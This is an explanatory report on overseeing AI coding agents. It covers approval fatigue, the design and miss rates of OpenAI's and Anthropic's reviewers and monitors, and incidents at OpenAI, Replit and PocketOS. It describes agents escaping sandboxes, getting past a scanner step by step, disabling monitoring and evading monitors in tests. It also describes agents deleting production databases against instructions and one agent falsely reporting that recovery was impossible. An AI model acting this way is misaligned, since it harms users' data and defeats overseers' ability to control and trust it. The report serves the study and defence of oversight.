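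People who stop approving each step can still watch and interrupt. Anthropic studied this in field data from early 2026. Blockchain News reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes this difference as small.

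Experienced users may interrupt more often because they are learning which actions to check. But users who approve each step can stop the agent by refusing, while those who have turned approval prompts off have to interrupt it, so some of the increase may be interruptions of actions they would otherwise have refused. The counts also don't include harmful actions that people failed to interrupt.

Interrupting an agent works best when its mistake is visible and unfolds slowly. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, includes one in which a user asked the agent to update a README file, a project's introductory document. The agent began running installation commands instead, so the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

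### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, a level that includes deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

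These figures cannot show that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode. Some, like the engineer at Gusto, choose manual approval for production work, where a mistake is more likely to count as serious. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if manual approval is safer for that work.

The difference could also come from how many sessions were flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, of which 10 contained serious unrequested harm. If Anthropic's systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although both modes were equally safe. Readers cannot rule this out because Anthropic did not publish the total number of sessions in either mode or the share that its systems flagged.

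Grading by a model also adds some uncertainty. The model had to infer from a transcript what the user wanted, and the classifier makes many of its mistakes on the same task. Random errors would affect both groups, but the model may also have judged manual and automatic sessions differently because their transcripts look different. Anthropic doesn't report checking the model's grades against those of human graders. The comparison is consistent with the result from the paid testers but adds little to it.

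### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people get worse at overseeing agents the more they do it. An agent takes over the work through which people practise weighing evidence and noticing when something is odd, so their skills decline and newcomers may never acquire them. Because the agent usually succeeds, its overseer watches passively and loses track of what it is doing. When it fails, the overseer has to step in with less knowledge of the situation and less practice at handling it. The argument is a version of the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983.

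The paper also describes a possible feedback loop, in which developers treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and train later models on it. A tired user approves whatever is easy to approve, so this training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which would make careful review harder still. The paper presents this as a risk and does not claim that the whole loop has been observed.

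Much of the support for the argument comes from research on older automation. Studies in aviation and medicine have documented automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion despite evidence against it, and complacency, the failure to monitor a system that seems reliable. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers had a device that warned of conflicts between aircraft. When the device failed near the end, considerably fewer of them noticed a conflict than when they had worked without it. Overseeing agents is clearly similar, though controllers are trained staff with a defined job, and the device did one fixed thing.

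Some of the evidence is about chatbots. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing with a chatbot is quite different from supervising an agent.

The evidence on agents themselves is more limited. In one study, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Others have described supervising coding agents as stultifying. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports, from a preliminary study of 12 people, that users are often unaware of their lapses in oversight. These findings support the claim that people oversee agents poorly. To show that overseeing agents makes people worse at it, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and test how many errors they catch.

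The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's figures does not fill this gap, because it happened within single sessions. It may reflect flagging attention, which a break could restore, rather than a lasting loss of skill. Experienced users interrupt more often, which is, if anything, evidence against such a loss, although nobody has shown that those interruptions were well chosen.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often while the next actions are already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. This second point is weaker because it also depends on how quickly tools for reviewers improve.

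### Showing reviewers the consequence

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a better interface helps. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, but a planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who does not know how the agent made the file.

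Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on dangerous requests.

| Approval screen | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the tool call added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's original limits and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
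| Same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but the reviewer had to compare this with the user's limits. Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers the facts in any form. Arranging the facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but with 20 people per screen, the difference from the plain log could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers did equally badly with both screens, approving 7 of 30 dangerous requests on each.

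Dangerous requests are far rarer in ordinary work, so mistaken refusals and extra reading time matter more. If 10 of 1,000 requests were dangerous, the reviewers' rates imply that people using the last screen would stop about three more dangerous actions than people using the first. They would also refuse about 58 more harmless actions and spend nearly five more hours reading. That could be worthwhile for payments or outgoing files, but hardly for every command. People who see a dangerous request only once in a hundred may also stop reading the extra information.

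An interface can even make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a screen that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve employees of a large technology firm judged whether an agent's answers were correct. They were right in 37 of 48 judgements (77%) with the new screen and 35 of 48 (73%) with the old one. When they spotted an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new screen instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new screen, at 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale. The screen put a green tick beside any requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was false, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect these ticks contributed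 to the higher confidence.

A summary for reviewers therefore needs a source other than the agent's own account. Hossain and colleagues used software that records the agent's actual tool calls and traces where each file came from. In a separate test, it detected 89.2% of violations. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the experiment does not show how reviewers respond when the software misses something.

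### Fewer decisions, more friction and easier work to check

People may also do better with fewer decisions. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 incidents and concluded that users need controls between full delegation and doing everything by hand. One such control is approving the agent's plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how the coding agent Devin asks the user to approve its plan and later to review the finished code. Plan approval suits risks that come from the user, such as a vague instruction, because the user can correct a misunderstanding before the work begins. It is weaker against prompt injection, which can divert the agent after the plan is approved, so individual checks on irreversible actions are still needed.

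Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate friction at important decisions. For example, a reviewer might have to record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or state the assumption behind her approval. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that a warning should interrupt the user and be easy to verify. In their experiment, ordinary security warnings often increased trust in the agent, apparently because people took them as a sign of openness. But if every prompt includes a question, reviewers soon click through the questions too. Mitchell and colleagues also note early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

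Organisations can change how reviewers work as well as the interface they use. Mitchell and colleagues suggest breaks, shifts, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI. They also suggest that the reviewer should not be the person who benefits from the agent's output. This is difficult with coding agents, because the user is usually also the reviewer.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. Anthropic's experiment did this once per tester. An employer could do it regularly to estimate each reviewer's miss rate and see when someone needs a rest. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge performance. They drew most of these remedies from research on earlier technology, and the remedies are still largely untested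 with people supervising agents.

The agent can also return work that is easier to check. *Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) compared ordinary requests to a coding agent with explicit contracts that set the task's limits and required the agent to report its changes, tests and known limitations. Reviewers rated the evidence higher under the contract in 22 of 30 paired comparisons and lower in none. Without a contract, agents almost never volunteered such details, and no reports stated known limitations, compared with 80% under the contracts. Work under the contracts used 13% more tokens (the units of text AI companies charge for) and took 38% longer.

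However, the reviewers were AI models, and all 64 pieces of work passed their hidden tests. Schmalbach therefore showed that contracts produce better documentation of correct work, but did not test whether they help a person find mistakes. The extra confidence that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed is a reason to test this before relying on contracts.

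## OpenAI's coding agents: review before an action and monitoring afterwards

A model called Auto-review checks some actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, before they run, both for customers and for OpenAI's own staff. Inside the company, a separate monitor reviews what agents have done and alerts people when something looks wrong.

Until April 2026, Codex users had much the same choice as Claude Code users before auto mode. By default, a sandbox let the agent read files, edit the project folder and run local commands without network access, and the agent had to ask a person for anything more. In Full Access mode, the sandbox restricted nothing. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI staff avoided the constant requests. A sizable minority had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets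 the agent run almost any code outside the sandbox. One settings file always allowed Codex to start an unrestricted copy of itself.

### A reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

Suppose a developer asks Codex to fix a failing test. The agent reads the code, edits a file and runs the test inside the sandbox, without review. It then needs a software package from the internet, but network access is off, so it asks to run the download outside the sandbox. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, explains that Codex sends this request to a separate reviewer agent instead of stopping to ask the developer. It does the same when the agent asks to edit a file outside the allowed folders, visit a new website or use a connected service that requires approval. Codex still asks the user before the agent operates a desktop application directly.

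The reviewer receives the exact request and a condensed record of the session, including the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can run read-only checks to fill in missing facts, but rarely does. Its policy is to block actions such as sending secrets to an untrusted destination, searching for passwords, weakening security broadly, or destroying data irreversibly. Like Claude Code's classifier, it can allow a risky action that the user explicitly requested.

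Unlike Claude Code's classifier, the Codex reviewer sees tool results and the agent's own account of its work. This lets it check more facts but also exposes it to planted instructions and persuasive excuses. Anthropic's classifier did worse with these inputs, but Trębacz and colleagues report no similar comparison, so it is hard to say which design is better.

If the reviewer approves the download, it runs. If the reviewer refuses, the working agent receives the reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround. The agent must then either find a materially safer route, such as using a package already on the computer, or stop and ask the developer. The turn ends after three refusals in a row, or ten within its last 50 reviews. This is stricter than Claude Code's current treatment of unattended runs, but it can leave a harmless job stalled overnight.

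A user can approve an action that the reviewer refused, but the approval covers only that exact action and one retry. The reviewer considers the user's approval when it checks the retry, and can still refuse if the policy does not let users override that kind of block.

### OpenAI's results for Auto-review

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the system with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them. The other 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval, but the reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer route, so it stopped to ask a person only three times. Interruptions therefore fell by a factor of 240 in this example, and OpenAI gives the general figure as roughly 200.

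Much of the convenience comes from the sandbox. With a tighter sandbox, the reviewer would get more requests and probably refuse more harmless ones. So OpenAI advises users who see too many reviews to adjust the sandbox to cover their ordinary work, for example by adding a scratch folder, before loosening the reviewer's policy.

To measure false alarms, OpenAI ran the reviewer on requests that employees had approved in March 2026. It approved 99.1% of them, so the false-alarm rate was at most 0.9% of reviewed requests. Some of the refusals may have been correct, because people readily approve dangerous commands and the employees probably made some mistakes. For the same reason, the reviewer's agreement with the employees is not evidence that the approved actions were safe.

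OpenAI measured misses on other cases, many of them synthetic, because its ordinary traffic contains few dangerous actions.

| Test set | Dangerous cases caught | Miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overeager actions | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Prompt injections that run remote code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Whole runs from the hard part of MonitoringBench, a test for monitors | 96.1% | 3.9% |

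The miss rate for overeager actions is lower than the 17% Anthropic reported in March, but Anthropic used 52 real actions and OpenAI used invented ones, so comparing the rates does not show which reviewer is better. The share of prompt injections caught also depends on which attacks OpenAI counted, and it fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer mostly allowed these extra cases because they were not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. This may be right, but it means that the test's labels and the reviewer's policy used different standards for what was dangerous. The attacks were also probably easier than those a determined attacker would use, since 5.83% of the attempts in Trajectory Labs' test succeeded against Codex with its reviewer on.

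The MonitoringBench result is also generous because OpenAI counted a run as caught if the reviewer would have refused any action in it, even a harmless step or one taken after the harm was done.

### Actions that never reach the reviewer

Auto-review's main limit, stated in OpenAI's documentation, is that it only evaluates requests to cross a sandbox boundary. In the snapshot, it evaluated 7.2% of actions. The sandbox stops the rest from reaching the network or other folders, but within the project folder the agent can still delete a day's unsaved work or write code with a security hole. Claude Code's auto mode similarly leaves project edits unreviewed, but Codex also leaves ordinary commands inside the sandbox unreviewed. If a user allows every "python" command, even fewer actions are reviewed, because those commands no longer need approval.

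Trębacz and colleagues add that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have refused. They also say the reviewer is not a defence against scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden goal. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or cause harm inside the sandbox. They recommend separate monitoring for these risks.

OpenAI also checks the code that agents write in the sandbox. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that examines every code change proposed inside the company. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself in the cloud, and 46% of those comments lead the author to alter the code, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. OpenAI chose to let the reviewer miss more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers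 stop using a tool that wastes their time. The paper warns that teams could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so the reviewer may overlook the same bugs as the agent that wrote it. OpenAI checks for this by comparing how often the reviewer makes useful comments on agents' code and on people's code, and considers the results similar. This is only indirect evidence, because a code author's response to a comment can't reveal a bug the reviewer never mentioned.

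### The monitor for OpenAI's own agents

In March 2026, a month before it released Auto-review, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its employees use. The monitor reads the whole record of a run, including what the agent saw, its tool calls and its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes as it works). OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking at a high reasoning setting as the monitor, and said it covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The monitor assigns a severity level to suspicious behaviour, and the more serious cases reach human reviewers within 30 minutes.

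IT Brief UK reports that the system had run for five months and read tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, and OpenAI's safety oversight and security response teams investigated them. Many of these conversations came from employees deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

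If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, moderate alerts occurred in at most one run in 20,000. Nobody could read tens of millions of runs by hand, so human investigation is possible only because of the AI layer. With around 200 moderate alerts a month, people can look at each case properly, which is very different from approving a command every few minutes.

The drawback of monitoring afterwards is the delay. An agent can delete a database or publish a file in seconds, and an alert half an hour later cannot prevent that. The alert can still help people revoke a leaked password, restore data from a backup or stop an agent that has hours of work left. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that a shorter delay could eventually allow the monitor to check actions before they happen.

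### Why employee reports don't give the miss rate

OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately, and others that nobody had reported. This shows that the monitor catches the cases employees notice, but its miss rate depends mostly on cases they don't notice.

Suppose agents misbehave in 100 runs. Employees notice and report 10 of these because the agent did something obvious, such as deleting a file they needed. The monitor flags all 10, plus 40 of the 90 that employees overlooked. It has caught every reported case but missed half of all the cases. The obvious cases are likely to be easier for the monitor too, so its perfect score on them doesn't show how well it catches the others. Anthropic's set of 52 overeager actions had a similar bias.

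The number of reports matters too. If employees had reported 20 cases and the monitor had flagged all of them, its true miss rate on such cases could still be as high as about 14%.

A better estimate would come from runs that the monitor did not flag. OpenAI could have people examine a random sample, but if serious misbehaviour occurs in one run in 20,000, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none. OpenAI could also plant known misbehaviour and count how much the monitor finds. This would give a precise detection rate for the planted cases, but that rate may not hold for real cases that look different.

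The absence of alerts at the highest level has the same weakness. It may mean that no agent schemed, but an agent that did would try to hide it from the monitor, so the monitor is most likely to miss these cases.

An outside review by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July 2026, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report. A miss rate calculated only from the runs the monitor read would leave out any unreviewed runs.

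### Judging single actions and judging sequences

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model that could work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not revealed, and the company paused access.

In one case, the user told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions asked for results on a public website, and the model followed those instead. The sandbox should have prevented this, but the model kept trying for about an hour and got out. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped them. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own submissions.

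In another case, an automated scanner blocked the model's attempt to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, but the model then got past the scanner through a series of steps. OpenAI uses the case to argue that each step can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome. Catching this involves checking where the sequence of actions is leading, as well as whether each action is allowed.

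Auto-review falls between these. It receives a record of earlier steps, so it can detect that a requested upload contains a file the agent should not have opened. But it examines that record only when the agent asks to cross the boundary, and it decides only on the current request. An agent that never asks can work for hours without any assessment of where its work is heading.

OpenAI built a new monitor that follows the whole run as it happens. If the agent seems to be getting around a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the work and decides whether to continue. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and gave users a clearer view of the agent's actions. OpenAI then restored limited access.

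This arrangement rarely needs a person's review, but the person then has to make a harder decision than usual. Someone who returns to a paused session may have to understand hours of the agent's work. They also want the job finished, which gives them a reason to accept the agent's explanation and let it continue.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before and judged everything they missed to be of low severity, but it gives no numbers. The model did not always repeat its original behaviour in the replays. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards with these incidents in mind, so they may do less well on new kinds of failure.

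One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to end every process the agent had permission to stop on the pod it was using. The command timed out before it took effect. A low rating makes sense in a record of actual damage, but it seems too lenient in a test of a monitor, because the monitor missed a dangerous action and luck prevented the harm.

OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. It had deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious and was still working to reduce unnecessary interruptions, which suggests that false alarms were a problem.

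### The Medicare incident and the cost of delay

On June 18, 2026, an experimental OpenAI model gained access to non-public parts of a statistics service belonging to Services Australia, a government agency. The service reports figures on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says this happened during internal training and evaluation. The model had only been asked to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, using published statistics. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate figures, and wrote files to the service. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model opened anyone's medical records.

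The incident counts as a technical risk in this report because no user asked for the access and OpenAI does not describe any planted instruction. The model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Developers commonly run unreleased models this way, but it gives outsiders little protection if the model can reach the internet.

OpenAI discovered the access about eight weeks later, in mid-August, while reviewing old runs. It was reviewing them because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that OpenAI informed the Australian government on September 10 by emailing a publicly available address.

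The email came twelve weeks after the access. For the first eight weeks, nobody at OpenAI knew about the access, and a working monitor could have shortened that delay. After finding out, OpenAI took almost four more weeks to tell the government, and a monitor would not have changed that. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that the company had learnt to inform others "even with partial information". OpenAI is now reviewing tests as far back as November 2025 for other breaches.

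OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) suggests why no alert came in June. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. It had not monitored every training and evaluation run in which a model could use tools. The 99.9% coverage announced in March applied to internal coding traffic and did not include these runs.

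### Faster alerts and the people who receive them

OpenAI then extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for its more capable models. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Even if everyone meets these targets, an agent could continue for about an hour. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

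OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) gives a fuller account of the system, which is now a four-level cascade. The small classifiers come first, then an AI reviewer that reads recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, then an investigative agent that reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, a final automated investigation compares the agent's record with outside evidence, such as network logs, to determine whether to alert a person.

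NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that OpenAI also sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the first classifiers pass. This addresses part of the problem with employee reports. If the reviewer found three real cases in that sample, OpenAI could estimate that the classifiers had missed about 60 in all. The estimate would still omit anything the reviewer also failed to recognise. Internal Codex traffic and the largest training runs go straight to the reviewer.

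In September, a model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened containment. This was much faster than the eight weeks in the Medicare case, but one quick detection does not show how many other cases the system misses, and Diario TI notes that OpenAI published no detection rates. Notification also seems to have become faster. The News' *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours.

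Human review remains a bottleneck. False alarms are too common for OpenAI to page people at all hours for every kind of work, according to Diario TI. Only alerts from frontier training can page someone at night. Most others page people only during working hours, and OpenAI has switched off paging for internal Codex traffic. A monitor may therefore flag a coding agent within minutes, but the case may still have to wait for someone to look at it. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity automatically if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would make pausing the default when people are asleep, which is safer but would also stop some harmless runs.

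OpenAI also monitors customers' use of its most capable models when the models use tools, but it does not routinely send flagged cases to its own staff. Where the software supports it, the monitor pauses the conversation and shows the user what it found, and business customers can direct alerts to their security teams. This arrangement protects customers' privacy, but a small company without a security team may have only the user to judge an alert. The monitoring does not cover some ways of connecting to the models, and agreements not to retain data can limit what the monitor sees.

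### When reasoning becomes less reliable evidence

OpenAI's monitors depend partly on models writing down what they intend to do. In the July case with the scanner, the model stated in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was trying to get around the block. Such statements make the model's intent easy to detect. Without them, the monitor would have had to infer the intent from the model's actions.

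On September 3, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that this evidence had become less dependable in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of this control, up from 16.1% for Sol. A higher score makes monitoring harder because the model can more easily keep warning signs out of its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's safety documentation as describing a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use its reasoning.

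Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors. In these tests, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The tests show that Astra can evade the monitors, but not whether it tends to do so in ordinary work. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking reasoning.

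OpenAI cites a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. The simplest explanation is that Astra misbehaves less, which OpenAI's other alignment tests support. But a model that reveals less in its reasoning could also receive fewer flags for the same behaviour. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to judge both models by their actions alone, for example by checking which files they opened and what they sent.

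Training can make the problem worse. If a model earns a lower reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to leave the misconduct out of its reasoning but still engage in it. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has observed this. When a monitor flags a training example, OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data. This keeps misconduct visible in the model's reasoning, but a model that earned a high reward by misbehaving may learn to do it again. OpenAI has to discourage the behaviour another way, such as by correcting the task or the grading method.

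Auto-review and checks that use network logs are less exposed to the decline because they never read the hidden reasoning. However, the logs and the alerts based on them are useful only while they stay switched on. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring during ordinary coding work in two cases from October 2026, and that the company then began making the monitoring harder for agents to disable.

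## Deleted databases and leaked data: incidents at Replit and Meta

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a service that builds apps from requests in ordinary English. Replit's agent deleted his app's production database. Lemkin was relying mostly on instructions to the agent itself, whereas OpenAI's monitors run outside the agents they watch.

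### The code freeze at Replit

Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", during which the agent should have changed nothing. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, a file of standing instructions called replit.md also required the agent to show every proposed change and wait for explicit permission. The agent ran "npm run db:push" anyway, a command that usually alters a database's structure to match the code. SaaStr lost 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

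Lemkin published messages in which the agent admitted the deletion and claimed to have "panicked" because the database looked empty. These messages are weak evidence of what went wrong, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything. Lemkin had also asked a leading question, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, about whether the agent had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, provided better evidence of the deletion on July 20, when he acknowledged in a post reproduced by NDTV that the agent had deleted production data. SaaStr does not explain why the database looked empty before the command ran, so the exact sequence of events is uncertain.

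The freeze, which Fortune (2025) calls "a protective measure", was only a request to the model that no software enforced. A software team can enforce a freeze by having its servers reject every change, whoever sends it. Replit offered nothing similar, and SaaStr describes enforcing a freeze there as "simply impossible". The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reports that Lemkin tried again on July 20 and that the agent soon broke the new freeze too. He also said he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The repeated warnings did not work in either account, though SaaStr links them to the freeze and The Register links them to the agent inventing data.

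Replit also used a single database for previews, testing and production, so the agent was working on live records when it experimented with the app. Lemkin had not realised this.

The only automated check was the ability to restore an earlier version, which could help only after the deletion. SaaStr's account mentions no second model reviewing the agent's commands. Lemkin was meant to be the human check, but he could approve or refuse a change only if the agent requested his approval.

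A separate test database would have prevented the loss, because the command would have affected only test data. We can fairly safely infer that a reviewer model would also have had a good chance of blocking the command, since it needed only to detect that the user had forbidden all changes. An enforced approval prompt is less certain to have worked, because someone without a technical background could easily take "npm run db:push" for a routine step.

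### The false report about recovery

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that rolling back to an earlier saved state was impossible. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that included database changes.

Lemkin called this lying, but the agent may have had no reliable information. SaaStr says the agent lacked access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it was probably guessing. The false report could still have made a temporary loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it and started rebuilding. He told Fortune he would challenge such a claim in future.

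The database could be rolled back regardless of what the agent believed. Neon, which supplied Replit's databases, explains that its system can create a new branch of a database as it stood at a chosen moment. Operators can restore a database from its saved history even after an agent wipes the current version, as long as the agent cannot also delete the history. The damage was fairly small. Heise online reports that Lemkin described the product as a demo app, though it contained real data, and put his loss at about 100 hours of work.

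### Replit's separate databases

Replit responded mainly by changing its software. It began giving each app separate development and production databases, made restoring easier, and gave the agent access to the documentation it had lacked. It also worked on a planning mode that lets users discuss changes without the agent making any. SaaStr welcomed these measures but doubted that a planning mode amounts to an enforced freeze. Presumably the agent can make changes again as soon as the user leaves that mode.

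Replit states in its current documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database and can read it only through a read-only copy. The agent can still restructure the development database, and those changes reach production when the user publishes the app. Before applying them, Replit flags any that could remove data and lets the user test the app on a copy of the live database. It then waits for the user to approve the finished changes as a set.

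The arrangement still has gaps. If a user renames a column but does not confirm the rename when publishing, Replit deletes the column's data. The restriction covers only the database that Replit manages, so it probably doesn't protect an app that connects to a database elsewhere.

Restoring production data now takes a separate step, because Replit by default leaves databases unchanged when a user rolls back an app. This prevents a user who undoes a bad code change from also erasing recent customer orders. But a user who does not know about the separate step may think the data are gone, much as Lemkin nearly did. A restore can also do damage, since it replaces current data with older data, and Replit makes the user type "restore" before loading a scheduled backup.

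### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses. It already had separate test and production environments when it lost its production database on April 24, 2026 (the date given by the AI Incident Database). Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a login problem while working in the test environment. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

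The agent needed a credential to do so and found a token, which works like a password, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also gave access to everything else in the account. The agent sent Railway one delete command, which erased the production database in nine seconds.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website, the route people normally used, had 48 hours to undo it. The agent instead used the API, the interface through which programs send commands to Railway, where deletions took effect immediately.

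Crane had also given the agent written rules. When he asked for an explanation, the agent quoted one against guessing and another against running destructive commands in git, the version-control system, unless the user requested them. Crane concluded that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". The second rule also didn't cover this deletion, because deleting a storage volume is not a git command. A limit on a token can have gaps too, but an engineer can find them by testing which commands Railway refuses.

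It is unclear which AI-based and human checks were active. Crane writes that Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive actions, but he does not say whether Cursor was set to ask him before running commands. A reviewer model might have stopped the agent, since Anthropic and OpenAI both designed theirs to catch agents that search for credentials or use ones they happen to find. Separate environments give little protection if a credential for one also works in the other. A token restricted to the test environment would have been more dependable than a reviewer model, because Railway would have refused the deletion whatever the agent intended.

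Crane and Railway disagree about whether such a token was available. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered narrower ones, including some limited to a single project and environment, but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Either way, an ordinary customer ended up with a token far more powerful than the job required.

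### Three days without the data

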